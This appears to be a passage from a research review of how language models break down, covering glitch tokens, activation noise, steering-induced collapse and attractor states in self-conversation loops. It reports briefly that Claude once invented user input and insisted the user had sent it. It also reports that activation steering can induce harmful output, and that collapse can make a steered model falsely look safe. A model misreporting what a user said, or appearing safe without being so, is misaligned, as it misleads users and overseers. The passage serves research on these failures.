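The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, on every token in three vocabularies. Each model had to copy the token, spell it out with hyphens and count its characters. A token counted as a glitch token if a model failed any of the three tasks, and 7,895 of the 182,517 tokens (4.3%) met that definition. Three of the researchers sorted the failed responses separately, discussed their differences, and revised the categories until they agreed on five types of symptom. The table gives the range of each symptom's share across the seven models.

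| Symptom | Example | Copying failures | Spelling failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | GPT-4 copied `]!=` as `]=!=` | 30–80% | 8–47% |
| Repeating the question or asking for clarification | GPT-4 replied that there was no string to spell, for "ContainerGap" | 16–28% | 18–35% |
| Spelling mistake | Llama 2 13B copied the German "wurden" as "werden" | 2–27% | 26–47% |
| Unrelated answer | GPT-3.5 Turbo copied " davidjl" as "justice" | 1–16% | 3–18% |
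| Stated inability | GPT-4 described a string of punctuation as empty | 0–1% | 0–3% |

Only GPT-4 ever responded that it couldn't do the task. All failures in the counting task were "unrelated answers" because the researchers put every wrong number in that category.

The categories are less distinct than they appear in the table. GPT-4's replies about a missing string and an empty one are nearly the same, but they are listed under different symptoms. "Random characters" applies by definition only to tokens without letters, so its share depends partly on the model's vocabulary. Such tokens made up 48% of GPT-4's glitch tokens and 5% of Llama 2 7B's. The researchers report an agreement of 0.90 on Kendall's W, where 1 is perfect. Kendall's W compares rankings, so it doesn't show that they put the same responses in the same categories.

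Many of the 7,895 tokens probably aren't rare in training. "Wurden", for example, is a very common German word, and language models are generally bad at counting letters. Llama 2 7B and 13B share a vocabulary and training data, so a token that never occurred in training should fail in both, but their lists overlap by only about a third. The listed tokens also made up 2% to 3% of the text in three popular collections of instructions and chats, which would be surprising if hardly anyone wrote them. The percentages in the table therefore describe failures on three simple tasks, and rarity in training is only one of the causes.

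### Glitch tokens in current models

Current open models still fail these tests on many tokens. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) ran the same three tasks on the full vocabularies of ten open models, including Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and GLM-4.7. The models failed at least one task on 12% to 19.5% of tokens, and failed the copying task on 7% to 10%. These rates are higher than those from 2024, but the prompts and scoring rules differ, so the comparison doesn't show that the problem has got worse. Larger models did somewhat better than smaller ones in the same family.

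The best evidence that the token is at fault comes from replacing it. Tang and colleagues kept the text the same but gave the model different tokens that spell it. On average, 85% of the failing tokens then passed all three tests, or 82% when only copying counts. They got these rates by searching for the best replacement for each token. Splitting each token into the two pieces it was built from repaired only 38% to 44% of them in three models. Replacing the tokens also helped outside the tests. One model described "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, as a fort-building game, but gave the right answer when the same string was split into different tokens.

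Tokens absent from training seem to be a small minority. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, found about 936 tokens in GPT-OSS, out of some 200,000, whose stored numbers were so small that they probably never occurred in training. Nearly all were reserved markers or stray bytes that people would never type. The tokens that caused visible trouble had apparently occurred in training, but rarely. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 returned a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The model had evidently learned roughly what the token meant but not how to write it.

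DeepSeek's V3 and R1 also have glitch tokens. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) describes tests in which the models treated the token " Nameeee" as an emoji or a mathematical expression.

The evidence for the newest commercial models is weaker. Tang and colleagues cite one online report each for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. The GPT-6 report is a user's complaint about an endless repetition loop, which can have many causes besides a rare token. The Claude report, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, describes a user sending only the words "see the below" and a dash. Claude writes the missing material itself, as a base model would, and then insists that the user sent it. The likely cause is the unfinished prompt, since none of the words is rare.

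### Different causes, similar outputs

Repeated-token divergence and glitch tokens have different causes. "Poem" is a well-trained token that causes problems only when hundreds of copies trigger a circuit that normally handles the start of a text. "TheNitrome" can cause problems even when it appears once, because the model learned too little about it in training. Holding a sink neuron at its ordinary value, a remedy for repeated-token divergence, should not help with "TheNitrome" because it adds no knowledge of the token.

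The outputs are much more alike. Both causes can produce detached output, such as curry dishes in reply to a question about a game studio, or a trip to the beach in reply to 5,000 copies of "golden". Both can also lead to strings of meaningless characters, refusals, or requests for clarification. Noise in ordinary spelling produces some of the same results. This fits the idea of default outputs, since a token with no learned meaning and an instruction diluted by 1,000 copies of one word both leave the model with little information about the request.

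The comparison is limited because different researchers described the outputs of different models, and nobody has sorted both sets of outputs into the same categories. The proportions of failures certainly differ, though. Garbled copies of punctuation are the most common copying failure with glitch tokens, while long runs of one word more often lead to miscounts and responses that reach the token limit.

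A developer who sees only a strange reply often can't tell which fault produced it. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* describes an initial suspicion that Claude was displaying other users' prompts. Small changes to the input can help identify the cause. If adding a space inside the suspicious string makes the reply normal, the token is probably at fault. If shortening the run of words makes it normal, the number of copies is the more likely cause.

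## Noise added inside the model

A typo's effect on a language model's activations depends on the word, the tokenizer and the rest of the prompt, so a 10% typo rate can be mild in one prompt and severe in another. Some researchers therefore add noise directly to the activations, which lets them set the size of the disturbance exactly and confine it to one layer or one token.

The usual disturbance is *Gaussian noise*, which adds a separate random number to each activation, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Activations differ greatly in size between models, so noise that is trivial in one model may be overwhelming in another. For this reason, researchers often measure noise relative to the activations. If $h$ is the list of activations for one token and $\|h\|$ is its length (the square root of the sum of the squares), noise of relative size $\sigma$ gives

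$$h' = h + \sigma\,\|h\|\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\|\varepsilon\|},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a list of random numbers. At $\sigma = 1$, the noise is as long as the activations.

Steering pushes the activations in a chosen direction instead of a random one, which makes a push of the same length far more effective. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, found the direction that best separates a model's activations on English sentences from those on Chinese ones. Adding it at one layer of Qwen3.5-2B made 99.4% of the characters Chinese in replies that would otherwise have been in English, compared with 2.7% for a random push of the same length. Random pushes do less because a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction the model uses. This model has 2,048 activations per token at each layer, so noise as long as the activation vector typically moves it by only about 1/45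 of that length along any single direction.

### How accuracy falls

Jerge and Evans (2026), in *NoisyCoconut*, measured accuracy in five open models with noise from zero to 50 times the length of the activations. Before a model wrote its answer, they fed its final activations back in as the next input, for up to eight steps, and added the noise at the first step. (One model, GPT-OSS-20B, wrote degenerate text under this procedure even without noise, so they fed back its first-layer activations instead.)

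Accuracy was still within 2% to 5% of the clean score at a noise level of 0.2, then fell steeply and levelled off near chance. A sigmoid (S-shaped) curve fitted the results for every model with an $R^2$ of at least 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit. Jerge and Evans suggest that this shape indicates a phase transition, in which the model absorbs small disturbances until the noise passes a critical level and overwhelms the signal.

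The curve doesn't establish that. Accuracy has to get from the clean score down to chance somewhere in so wide a range of noise, and a sigmoid fits most smooth declines of this kind. Simple geometry also produces one. Language models rescale their activations before most computations, which discards their length and keeps their direction. Since random noise is nearly at right angles to the original activations, the part of the rescaled activations that still points the original way is about

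$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}.$$

This is 98% at $\sigma = 0.2$, 71% at 1, 24% at 4 and 2% at 50. The formula gives an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale, although it contains no threshold.

As with typos, the average combines questions that fail at different noise levels. Jerge and Evans ran each question five times at a noise level of 0.2. On 1,000 school maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer all five times for 514 problems, and 91% of those answers were right. When only two of the five runs agreed, the shared answer was right 43% of the time. Some problems are evidently much closer to failing than others. The runs also disagreed for reasons other than noise, since taking a majority vote over five runs without noise raised accuracy from 71.0% to 76.4%.

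Accuracy also doesn't show what replaced the right answers. The published counts for the clean maths runs omit 100 to 200 of the 1,000 responses in three of the models, without explanation. If those responses were unreadable, they would be the most interesting ones here. A better test for a distinct failure state would fix the noise at a moderate level and check whether individual outputs split into normal and badly broken, with few in between.

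At some noise levels, models mixed Chinese into their answers to English questions. A switch of language can be harmless or even coincide with a better answer, so the outputs need reading. In one printed example, a model was asked how many pieces of popcorn someone has to eat. When it answered in English, it halved the wrong number and got 247, but its Chinese answer, 285, was correct.

### What the output becomes

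The most detailed counts come from *looped* language models, which save memory by passing the activations through the same block of layers several times for each token. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) tested eight small ones, with at most 3.5 billion parameters each. Five of these, including the four Ouro models, are *carry loops*, the paper's term for models in which the prompt enters once, before the first pass, and later passes receive only the activations. The researchers added noise to the activations where the prompt enters and had the models decode greedily.

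The table shows how the assistant version of Ouro-2.6B responded to three sets of safety prompts, many of them harmful requests. The second column measures how many words the response shares with the model's response to the same prompt without noise. A response counts as broken if it is nearly empty, if more than half of its five-word sequences are repeats, or if fewer than 30% of its characters are letters or digits.

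| Relative noise | Overlap with clean response | Broken | Over 30% non-Latin letters | Contains a refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3% | 1% | 66% |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 3% | 1% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 4% | 1% | 65% |
| 1 | 0.59 | 4% | 1% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.31 | 6% | 1% | 57% |
| 4 | 0.00 | 88% | 4% | 1% |
| 8 | 0.01 | 75% | 15% | 1% |
| 12 | 0.01 | 67% | 16% | 0% |

The overlap falls steadily from the lowest noise level, while the share of broken responses barely changes until the noise reaches 4. This is better evidence of a change in the kind of failure than any accuracy curve, because both measures come from the same responses. It is unclear how sudden the change is, because Olszowiec and colleagues tested no noise levels between 2 and 4. The smaller Ouro-1.4B went through an intermediate stage, with 3% of responses broken at noise level 1, 29% at 2 and 76% at 4.

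Low overlap at small noise levels mostly reflects different wording. At a noise level of 0.25, the noisy and clean runs of the Ouro models agreed on the most probable first token for 92% to 98% of prompts. Each different token changes the context for the next ones, so after 100 tokens they agreed on only 26% to 48%. The noisy responses were still about as good as the clean ones.

At a noise level of 2, the models still wrote fluently but often misread a word. Ouro-2.6B answered a request for a racist statement on social media with advice on posting in Urdu. Another response treated a question about how to manufacture an accident as one about manufacturing an audit. Ouro-1.4B answered a question about hiding a body with tips on keeping a body healthy. Maddula recorded the same kind of comprehension failure for encoded requests, but here the text of the prompt was unchanged.

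Misreadings also explain some of the lost refusals. Ouro-1.4B refused 73% of the safety prompts without noise and about 25% at a noise level of 2. Olszowiec and colleagues read 73 on-topic responses in which the refusal had disappeared. Only 12 followed the harmful request. Another 24 answered a harmless misreading, 25 started to reason about the request without reaching an answer, and the other 12 were role-play or fell into smaller categories.

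In the reasoning version of Ouro-2.6B, by contrast, refusals rose from 21% to 59% at the same noise level (the study's main text gives 82%). The model seems to fall back on a stock refusal, but part of the rise comes from the scoring rule, which looked for refusal phrases only in the first 400 characters. Without noise, 97% of responses opened with a passage of reasoning, which could push a refusal past that limit. At a noise level of 2, only 15% did, so more refusals came early enough to count.

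At noise levels of 4 and above, almost nothing the carry loops wrote was about the prompt. Some responses were repetition loops, as when Ouro-1.4B answered a request about fake IDs by repeating a piece of Russian text. Others were detached, as when Ouro-2.6B answered the request for a racist statement with a Python program that checks for palindromes. As the noise increased further, the share of broken responses in the table fell from 88% to 67% and foreign scripts became more common. The responses not counted as broken weren't necessarily fluent, because the rule for broken text detects repetition and symbols but not invented words. For example, "Nimento, Ouver may deal", a phrase Ouro-1.4B produced, would not count as broken if the model wrote it only once.

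The disappearance of refusals counts against the idea that a model defaults to a stock refusal whenever it cannot read a prompt. If it did, refusals should have become more common under heavy noise. A possible explanation is that the noise also covered the formatting that surrounds a user's message in a chat. Without that formatting, nothing marks the text as a conversation with an assistant, and the model may instead produce text like its pretraining data. Olszowiec and colleagues describe the unrelated Python, maths and invented chats as typical of the training data, which is consistent with this explanation, although they did not compare the proportions of each in the outputs and the training data.

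This explanation depends on which positions in the prompt received noise, and the study is inconsistent about that. According to the main text, only the last position did, but the formula in the appendix adds noise to every position. The misread words came from the middle of the prompts, so the appendix is probably right.

Olszowiec and colleagues call the result *prompt amnesia* because, in their view, noise erases the prompt from the only place that stores it, but "erases" may be too strong. Ouro also has 2,048 activations per token, so at a noise level of 4, the noise along the direction of any one token's embedding (the list of numbers with which the token enters the model) is typically about $4/\sqrt{2048}$, or 9%, of the embedding's length. If different tokens' embeddings pointed in roughly unrelated directions, a program built for the purpose could still identify most of the tokens.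 The information may therefore survive in a form that the model has never learned to use.

### Where the noise enters

The other three models in the study are *re-read loops*, which start each token from random activations and receive the prompt again at every pass. Noise 50 times as large as the starting activations hardly affected them. Huginn, for example, gave broken responses to 10% of prompts without noise and 10–14% with it. This is unsurprising, because the noise only replaced one random start with another and left the prompt intact. The comparison shows how much the effect of noise depends on where it is added, but it doesn't show that re-read loops would be less affected by a damaged prompt.

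Ordinary models can be just as sensitive to where the noise enters. Khalid, Shapsough and Zualkernan (2026), in *Noise Steering for Controlled Text Generation*, had five small models write very short Arabic stories for children's reading tests, and added noise to make the plots more varied. They left the prompt alone and added noise to each new token as the model generated it, reducing the amount as the story went on. The noise entered at the token's embedding, the output of the attention step in selected layers, or the *residual stream*, the running list of activations that each layer reads and adds to.

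A story counted as collapsed if it degenerated into repetitive or incoherent text. Each figure in the table covers 50 stories. The last column shows results from random sampling at a temperature of 1.8 from the 40 most probable tokens, with no internal noise.

| Model | Embedding noise | Attention noise | Residual-stream noise | High temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 22% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
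| AceGPT 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 84% |
| Fanar 9B | 22% | 34% | 0% | 2% |
| Jais 8B | 2% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 44% | 0% | 50% |

Embedding noise ruined every story Phi-4-mini wrote, while residual-stream noise ruined none. Khalid and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited training in Arabic and to embedding noise entering early and spreading through every later layer.

The amount of noise may matter as much as where it is added. For the residual stream, they set the standard deviation of the noise to 17.5% of the activations' typical size, but they give no such formula for the embeddings. Embeddings are often much smaller than the activations in later layers, so if they used the same absolute amount of noise for both, it disturbed the embeddings far more relative to their size. Phi-4-mini kept collapsing when they reduced the embedding noise, which suggests that the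 model is fragile there, but the results in the table aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

A model's weakness to one kind of noise also predicts little about its weakness to another. AceGPT withstood noise at all three internal locations but collapsed in 84% of its stories at high temperature. Fanar did almost the reverse. Golsefid found the same pattern with different kinds of damaged text.

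Khalid and colleagues cut the highest collapse rate under attention noise to 2% by multiplying the noise at each step by a measure of how concentrated the model's attention was. They attribute this to the timing, since the noise is strongest when the model focuses on a few earlier tokens and is likely to repeat itself. But the multiplier lies between 0 and 1, so it could also have worked by reducing the total amount of noise. Comparing it with a fixed level of noise of the same average size would show whether the timing helps.

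Stories that didn't collapse could still get worse. With residual-stream noise, the average quality score from an automatic judge fell from 4.6 to 3.7 out of 10 for Phi-4-mini and from 8.1 to 7.0 for Jais.

### Steering until the output collapses

Strong enough steering also breaks models. Srivastav steered output between English, Chinese and Spanish at every layer of several models, which gave 20 combinations of model and direction. Strong steering in the late layers caused some kind of failure in all 20. These failures typically began about three quarters of the way through the layers. Repetition rose in the later layers, and in 19 of the 20 combinations the output also became less diverse.

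The failures differed even within one model. When Srivastav pushed Qwen3.5-2B strongly from Chinese to English in its late layers, the model repeated itself and put nearly all its probability on a few tokens. When pushed from English to Chinese, it could become just as repetitive while its probabilities stayed more spread out. Each response was at most 40 tokens long, so these tests can't show whether the repetition would have continued.

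On 200 easy science questions, moderately steering Qwen3.5-2B towards Chinese reduced its accuracy from 92.0% to 80.5%, mostly because fewer responses ended in a valid answer. Of the valid answers, 92.5% were correct. With strong steering, every response was in Chinese but none gave a valid answer, so a score for language alone would have missed the collapse.

A model that loses the signal for a language seems to fall back on the one it presumably knows best. When Srivastav removed the part of the activations along the Chinese-English direction at the last layer of Qwen3.5-2B, the share of Chinese characters in responses that should have been in Chinese fell from 89% to 18%, and the model mostly wrote English instead. Pushing models towards English was also easier than pushing them away from it in all eight comparisons that involved English. However, noise sometimes has the opposite effect,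 as when English prompts produced Chinese output.

Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, estimated how strongly a model's activations must be pushed before its output collapses. When a neuron is active, it adds to the activations along its own fixed direction. Liu took 24 random neurons in each of eight models, pushed the activations along each neuron's direction with increasing strength, and recorded the strength at which the text became highly repetitive. The second column gives the average of these strengths, as a multiple of the activations' length.

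| Model | Strength at collapse | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.79 | 184 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.65 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.62 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.46 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.43 | 27.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.38 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.37 | 9.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.31 | 1.1 |

Seven of the models collapse when the push is roughly one and a half times as long as the activations. At that point the activations have turned about 56 degrees towards the neuron's direction, and they soon point in much the same direction regardless of the prompt. Gemma collapses after a turn of only 17 degrees.

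Liu explains Gemma's behavior using the participation ratio, roughly the number of dimensions that share the activations' length. Gemma's ratio of 1.1 means a single dimension accounts for nearly all of that length. The information the model uses is presumably in the remaining dimensions, where the values are small, so even a modest perturbation overwhelms them.

A rough calculation supports this. If the ratio is defined in the usual way, a value of 1.1 means the other dimensions together have about 22% of the dominant one's length. A push of 0.31 times the total is then about 1.4 times as long as the other dimensions together, which is close to the figure for the other models. Rounding in the published ratio alone means the 1.4 could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.0, so the close match may be partly luck.

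Among the other seven models, the ratio predicts little. Phi-3.5-mini has a low ratio but is about as robust as Qwen3-4B. The correlation across all eight models is 0.67, which is not statistically significant in so small a sample. The averages also obscure differences between neurons, and Phi's average fits its individual neurons poorly. Gemma's low threshold does not mean that the model is fragile in normal use. Its design limits how far any one neuron can move the activations, and the model collapses only when a researcher adds the direction from outside.

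Below the collapse point, steering can cause specific errors in readable text. Pushing along one neuron's direction in Llama-3.1-8B made the model multiply when asked to add, starting at a strength of about 0.3, while the text began to break down only at about 1.1. In Qwen3.5-2B, pushing along one neuron's direction produced stock output even with the prompt intact: the model answered every simple sum with "mathematically impossible".

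Collapse can also make a steered model look safe. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, steered Qwen3.5-27B with the average difference between its own activations and those of a copy fine-tuned to write insecure code. They gave it harmful requests and measured the share of responses that were both harmful and coherent. That share rose from 0.3% at strength 1 to 37.4% at strength 2.5, then fell to zero at strength 5. (These strengths multiply a vector of a different length, so they aren't comparable with Liu's.) The average coherence score was 94 out of 100 at strength 1 and 4 at strength 5, where only 4 of 313 responses were coherent enough to count. Judged by the harmful share alone, strengths 1 and 5 would look about equally safe.

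## Models that keep reading their own output

A model's output becomes its next input in long conversations and when agents reread their earlier work. The input can then drift into unfamiliar text even without typos, noise or steering. Each output differs a little from the human text the model learned from, so the next output follows text that is already slightly unusual. The difference can grow every round because nothing from outside corrects it.

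Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* proposes that copies of Claude, left to talk to each other, end up on spiritual themes because a bias too small to notice in one answer could accumulate over hundreds of exchanges. If, for illustration, each message multiplied the odds of a spiritual theme by 1.1, a 1% chance would rise to only 1.1% after one message. After 60 messages, the odds would be multiplied by $1.1^{60}$, or about 300, and the chance would be roughly 75%.

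*Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) writes such a loop as $a_{t+1} = F(a_t)$, where $F$ is one round of reading and writing. A *fixed point* is a text that $F$ leaves unchanged. A *cycle* is a set of texts that repeat in the same order. An *attractor* is a fixed point, a cycle or a wider region that draws in other starting points, and those starting points are its *basin*. Taking square roots repeatedly brings any positive number towards 1, so 1 is a fixed point and an attractor. Subtracting a number from 1 turns 0.3 into 0.7 and back, which is a cycle but not an attractor, since starting at 0.31 gives a separate cycle between 0.31 and 0.69.

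Language models usually choose tokens at random, so researchers use "attractor" more loosely, for a kind of text that a loop tends to enter and stay in. Whether a loop has one depends on the task as well as the model. In *Geometric Dynamics*, repeated paraphrasing settled, while repeatedly negating a text with the same model kept producing new material. Some loops settle more in tone than in content. In the telephone-game experiments in *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), models rewrote each other's texts, and the texts' toxicity, positivity and difficulty moved towards stable values.

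### Paraphrases that alternate

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. The models tended to alternate between two versions rather than move further from the original each time. For example, GPT-4o-mini called the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, a "safeguard" in round 7, a "protection" in round 8 and a "safeguard" in round 9.

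They scored this with

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{d_3 + d_4 + \dots + d_M}{M-2},$$

where $M$ is the number of rounds and $d_i$ is the number of edits, relative to length, that separate the text after round $i$ from the text two rounds earlier. On English sentences, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. A text that stopped changing altogether would also score 1, so the score alone doesn't prove that there is a cycle. The better evidence is that texts from even rounds resembled each other more than they resembled texts from odd rounds.

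The two-step cycle persisted through most attempts to break it. It remained when Wang and colleagues switched at random between four prompts and, separately, when they alternated between four models. Raising the temperature made successive versions differ more, but the cycle continued until the text became nonsense. Editing 5% of the text after every round lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73 when the edits substituted synonyms and to 0.62 when they swapped words.

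Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to self-reinforcement, and the models did become more confident in their wording with each round. The task itself probably contributes too. A paraphrase must differ from its input but keep the meaning, so the text can't stay the same from one round to the next, but returning to the version before the input meets both requirements. When the instructions also required each paraphrase to differ from the version before its input, the models moved to a cycle of three. Generating ten candidates per round and keeping the most probable also favoured cycles, and choosing among the candidates at random weakened the pattern.

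A loop can settle into a very narrow range of paraphrases that are all correct and fluent, so an attractor isn't necessarily a failure state.

### A sea story without an end

The text broke down much more visibly when Wei and colleagues had a model continue Conrad's novella *Typhoon*. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct the opening paragraph and told it to continue in third-person prose, aboard the steamer *Nan-Shan*, with Conrad's characters. It wrote up to 150 tokens at a time, for between 32 and 8,464 steps. In the basic setting, its context held only the instructions and the ten most recent passages, which came to at most 1,500 tokens. Conrad's paragraph dropped out of the context after about ten steps, and from then on only the instructions connected the output to the novella.

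Wei and colleagues needed prose that became calmer or stormier on a schedule for an art installation, so they compared four ways of generating it. One let the loop run without intervention, and another added an instruction with the wind force at every step. Static steering pushed the activations towards calm or storm with a setting chosen for the target. Adaptive steering generated eight candidates with different settings and kept the one that a probe placed closest to the target. The table gives the share of passages that an automatic judge marked as degenerate in runs of 529 steps.

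| Method | Degenerate passages |
|---|---|
| No steering | 50% |
| Wind force in the prompt | 44% |
| Static steering | 65% |
| Adaptive steering | 58% |

Half of the passages were degenerate even without steering, so feeding the output back was enough to cause the problem. The rate was lowest with the extra instructions, perhaps because they gave the model fresh text at every step. In the longest runs, where the model saw its last 100 passages, 79% to 92% of passages were degenerate without a filter.

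Wei and colleagues sort the failures into three classes:

| Class | Subclass | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative drift | Invented characters | A Samuel Barrett studies a patient's chart |
| | Departed setting | The chief mate walks through knee-deep snow |
| Incoherence | Word repetition | "having" many times in a row |
| | Phrase repetition | The same sentence about a soft breeze, repeatedly |
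| | Garbled language | "MacWhirlights", a word made from the captain's name |
| Assistant behaviour | First person | Relief that a problem with a server is over |
| | Commentary on the text | A note that the story may need editing |
| | Self-reflection | An apology for inconsistent earlier responses |
| | Safety refusal | A refusal to injure someone |

The researchers set these classes in advance, and a passage can belong to several. A refusal repeated over and over counts as both a safety refusal and phrase repetition, so the rates for the classes don't add up to the totals above. Some boundaries are loose. For example, the judge's instructions classify any first-person story as assistant behaviour, even one narrated by a sailor. The judge was given each passage alone, so it could not detect contradictions with the previous passage.

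Narrative drift was common with all four methods, and incoherence was most common under static steering. Assistant behaviour, including refusals, appeared almost only in the two steered conditions, so refusals do not seem to result only from the model reading its own output. Steering towards a storm may have produced scenes violent enough to resemble the requests that post-training teaches models to refuse.

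When the instructions did less to tie the model to this particular story, it apparently drifted toward more familiar ones, much as the idea of default outputs predicts. In ten runs, Wei and colleagues removed the list of characters and the ban on new ones. Invented or borrowed characters then accounted for 72.5% of the times a passage named someone, compared with 4.2% under the full instructions. The most frequent newcomer was Marlow, who narrates Conrad's much better-known *Heart of Darkness*, and another was Wang Lung, the farmer in Pearl Buck's novel *The Good Earth*.

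### Recovery after bad passages

A model that keeps reading its own output can produce many bad passages without earlier failures causing later ones, if each new passage has the same chance of going wrong. To test whether earlier failures matter, Wei and colleagues collected 200 stretches of ten consecutive passages for each possible number of degenerate passages, from zero to ten, and had the model continue each stretch without steering. The share of clean continuations fell from 82% when none of the ten passages were degenerate to 28% when all of them were.

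The model could see only its instructions and the ten passages, so the difference must come from the text and not from how long the run had lasted. The test can't show which features of the text matter.

The number of bad passages seems to matter. In a separate test that started from 18 single passages, continuations were clean 83% of the time after a degenerate passage and 94% after a clean one. The comparison is rough because the passages were different, but the model apparently recovers easily from one bad passage and much less easily from ten. Similarly, planting one wrong fact in GPT-4o's biographies barely affected the next sentence.

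Even after ten degenerate passages, the model can still write a clean one. If the chance of a clean passage stayed at 28%, the model would write ten more degenerate passages in a row only about 4% of the time ($0.72^{10}$). But one clean passage still leaves nine degenerate ones in the context, and the test stopped after that one new passage, so nobody knows how often a recovery lasts.

The kind of failure also affects recovery. Wei and colleagues had a probe flag bad continuations, which the model then rewrote up to eight times. This raised the share of clean continuations by 14.6 percentage points overall. The gain was 19.0 points when the context consisted mostly of assistant behaviour, 11.6 for narrative drift and 5.3 for incoherence. Incoherent text therefore seems the hardest to escape, which makes sense if repeated wording reinforces itself. These figures measure how much rewriting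 helps, not how long each kind of failure lasts without it.

Ordinary mistakes can accumulate in the same way. According to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models make more errors on long tasks when they can see their own earlier errors. Hiding all but the most recent turns from Gemma 3 12B significantly improved its performance, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on the older turns. Prompting models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites experiments on Qwen3 models from 4 to 32 billion parameters in which the effect of earlier errors did not depend on model size but disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. Loops may therefore be less of a problem for reasoning models, at least on simple step-by-step tasks.

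### Chat models talking to themselves

Two copies of a chatbot talking to each other also form a loop. The loop is unusual because each copy receives polished offers of help instead of the user messages it was post-trained to respond to.

In experiments from February 2026, researchers let copies of the same model talk for 30 turns, with standing instructions to be a helpful assistant. They tried five openings, all of them open invitations to discuss anything. The end states were roughly consistent across the openings but differed between models:

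- GPT-5.2 designed systems. Its conversations turned into numbered versions of protocols and frameworks.
- Grok 4.1 Fast ended in streams of invented cosmic words.
- Claude Opus 4.5 discussed self-awareness, agreed that the conversation was over and then exchanged empty messages. It got stuck less than the others.
- Olmo 3 models covered varied topics and had no single end state, though some of their conversations became endless farewells.

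Changing the topic didn't reliably prevent this. When told to talk about climbing, GPT-5.2 began with ordinary advice, then drafted a line about how gyms grade their routes, and ended up repeating that line back and forth. A list of rules against frameworks and structured formats only delayed the habit, and a branching decision procedure had appeared by turn 22. With both the rules and the climbing topic, three conversations stayed on climbing but became extremely technical.

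Olmo's developers published copies of the models from different stages of post-training, so their conversations can be compared across stages. Copies from early in the first stage, which trains on example answers, repeated lists of safety policies followed by ever longer chains of postscripts. Later in that stage, both sides of the conversations repeated whole paragraphs word for word. In the next stage, which trains on preferences between answers, the conversations became varied again and included programming tutorials and a fantasy story with a plot. Early in the final stage, reinforcement learning, the models discussed physics and gene editing, but by step 2,300, four of the five conversations had shrunk to short, meditative phrases about being present.

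The researchers tentatively suggest that a long self-conversation takes a model so far from its post-training data that it reverts to behaving like a base model, which repeats patterns. The simple repetition in the earliest copies fits this. But if post-training steadily replaced base-model habits, the end states should have become steadily more varied, and instead their variety rose and fell. The repeated text was also often typical assistant language, such as offers to help, which a base model is not especially likely to produce. In *Typhoon*, assistant phrases appeared in the middle of a story. A loop may amplify whatever the latest training made most likely, whether or not that resembles base-model behavior.

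One reader of the results noticed that the open invitations all sounded faintly like hippie slogans, which could encourage spiritual talk. Another found that the two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from the start as if both were AIs, although this was not in the stated instructions, and suspected that those runs had used a different prompt. A third compressed the transcripts, which shrinks repetitive text more. Transcripts from GPT-5.2 and recent Claude models shrank by a factor of about 10 to 12, and those from some early-stage Olmo copies by a factor of 30 to 57.

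Debates on set topics reduce the worry about the wording of the invitations. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models argue opposite sides of 20 policy questions for up to 20 turns, and used a text-embedding model to compare the messages. Conversations between copies of the same model started in much the same region of the embedding space, but each model ended in its own region. The regions reappeared when the researchers repeated some of the debates and when they gave both sides neutral roles. Claude Haiku, for example, tended to comment on the conversation itself.

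When two different models debated each other, their final messages were on average 23.6% closer together than when each had debated itself. On a scale from 0, where a model stays at its own usual end point, to 1, where it reaches its partner's, Claude Haiku moved 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.67. These results establish that models have characteristic end points, but 20 turns are too few to show that a conversation would stay at one.

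Longer conversations provide some evidence that models can stay in a state once they reach it. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) tested 60-message conversations for the "spiritual bliss" state that Anthropic reported in 2025 for Claude Opus 4. In this state, gratitude and spiritual talk give way to symbols and very few words. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached it in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't.

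An automatic judge assigned every stretch of conversation to one of six phases leading up to this state. A conversation that settled into something else, such as endless protocol design, would still have to go into one of the phases, so the method can't reveal other end states.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues also found that the models gave safe responses to hazardous science questions more often when the questions followed a finished conversation. The researchers are cautious about attributing this to the spiritual content, since a conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek harder to misuse.

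### Moving a loop for good

If a loop has settled into an attractor, it should return after a small disturbance and move elsewhere only after a large one. Kaplanski (2026) tested this in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* by inserting text into 30-step loops, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. In the main version, the model repeatedly continued a text, with each new passage added to the end. The inserted text was written to look like a natural continuation. Kaplanski grouped the resulting texts into clusters by similarity and counted a move from one cluster to another as a switch.

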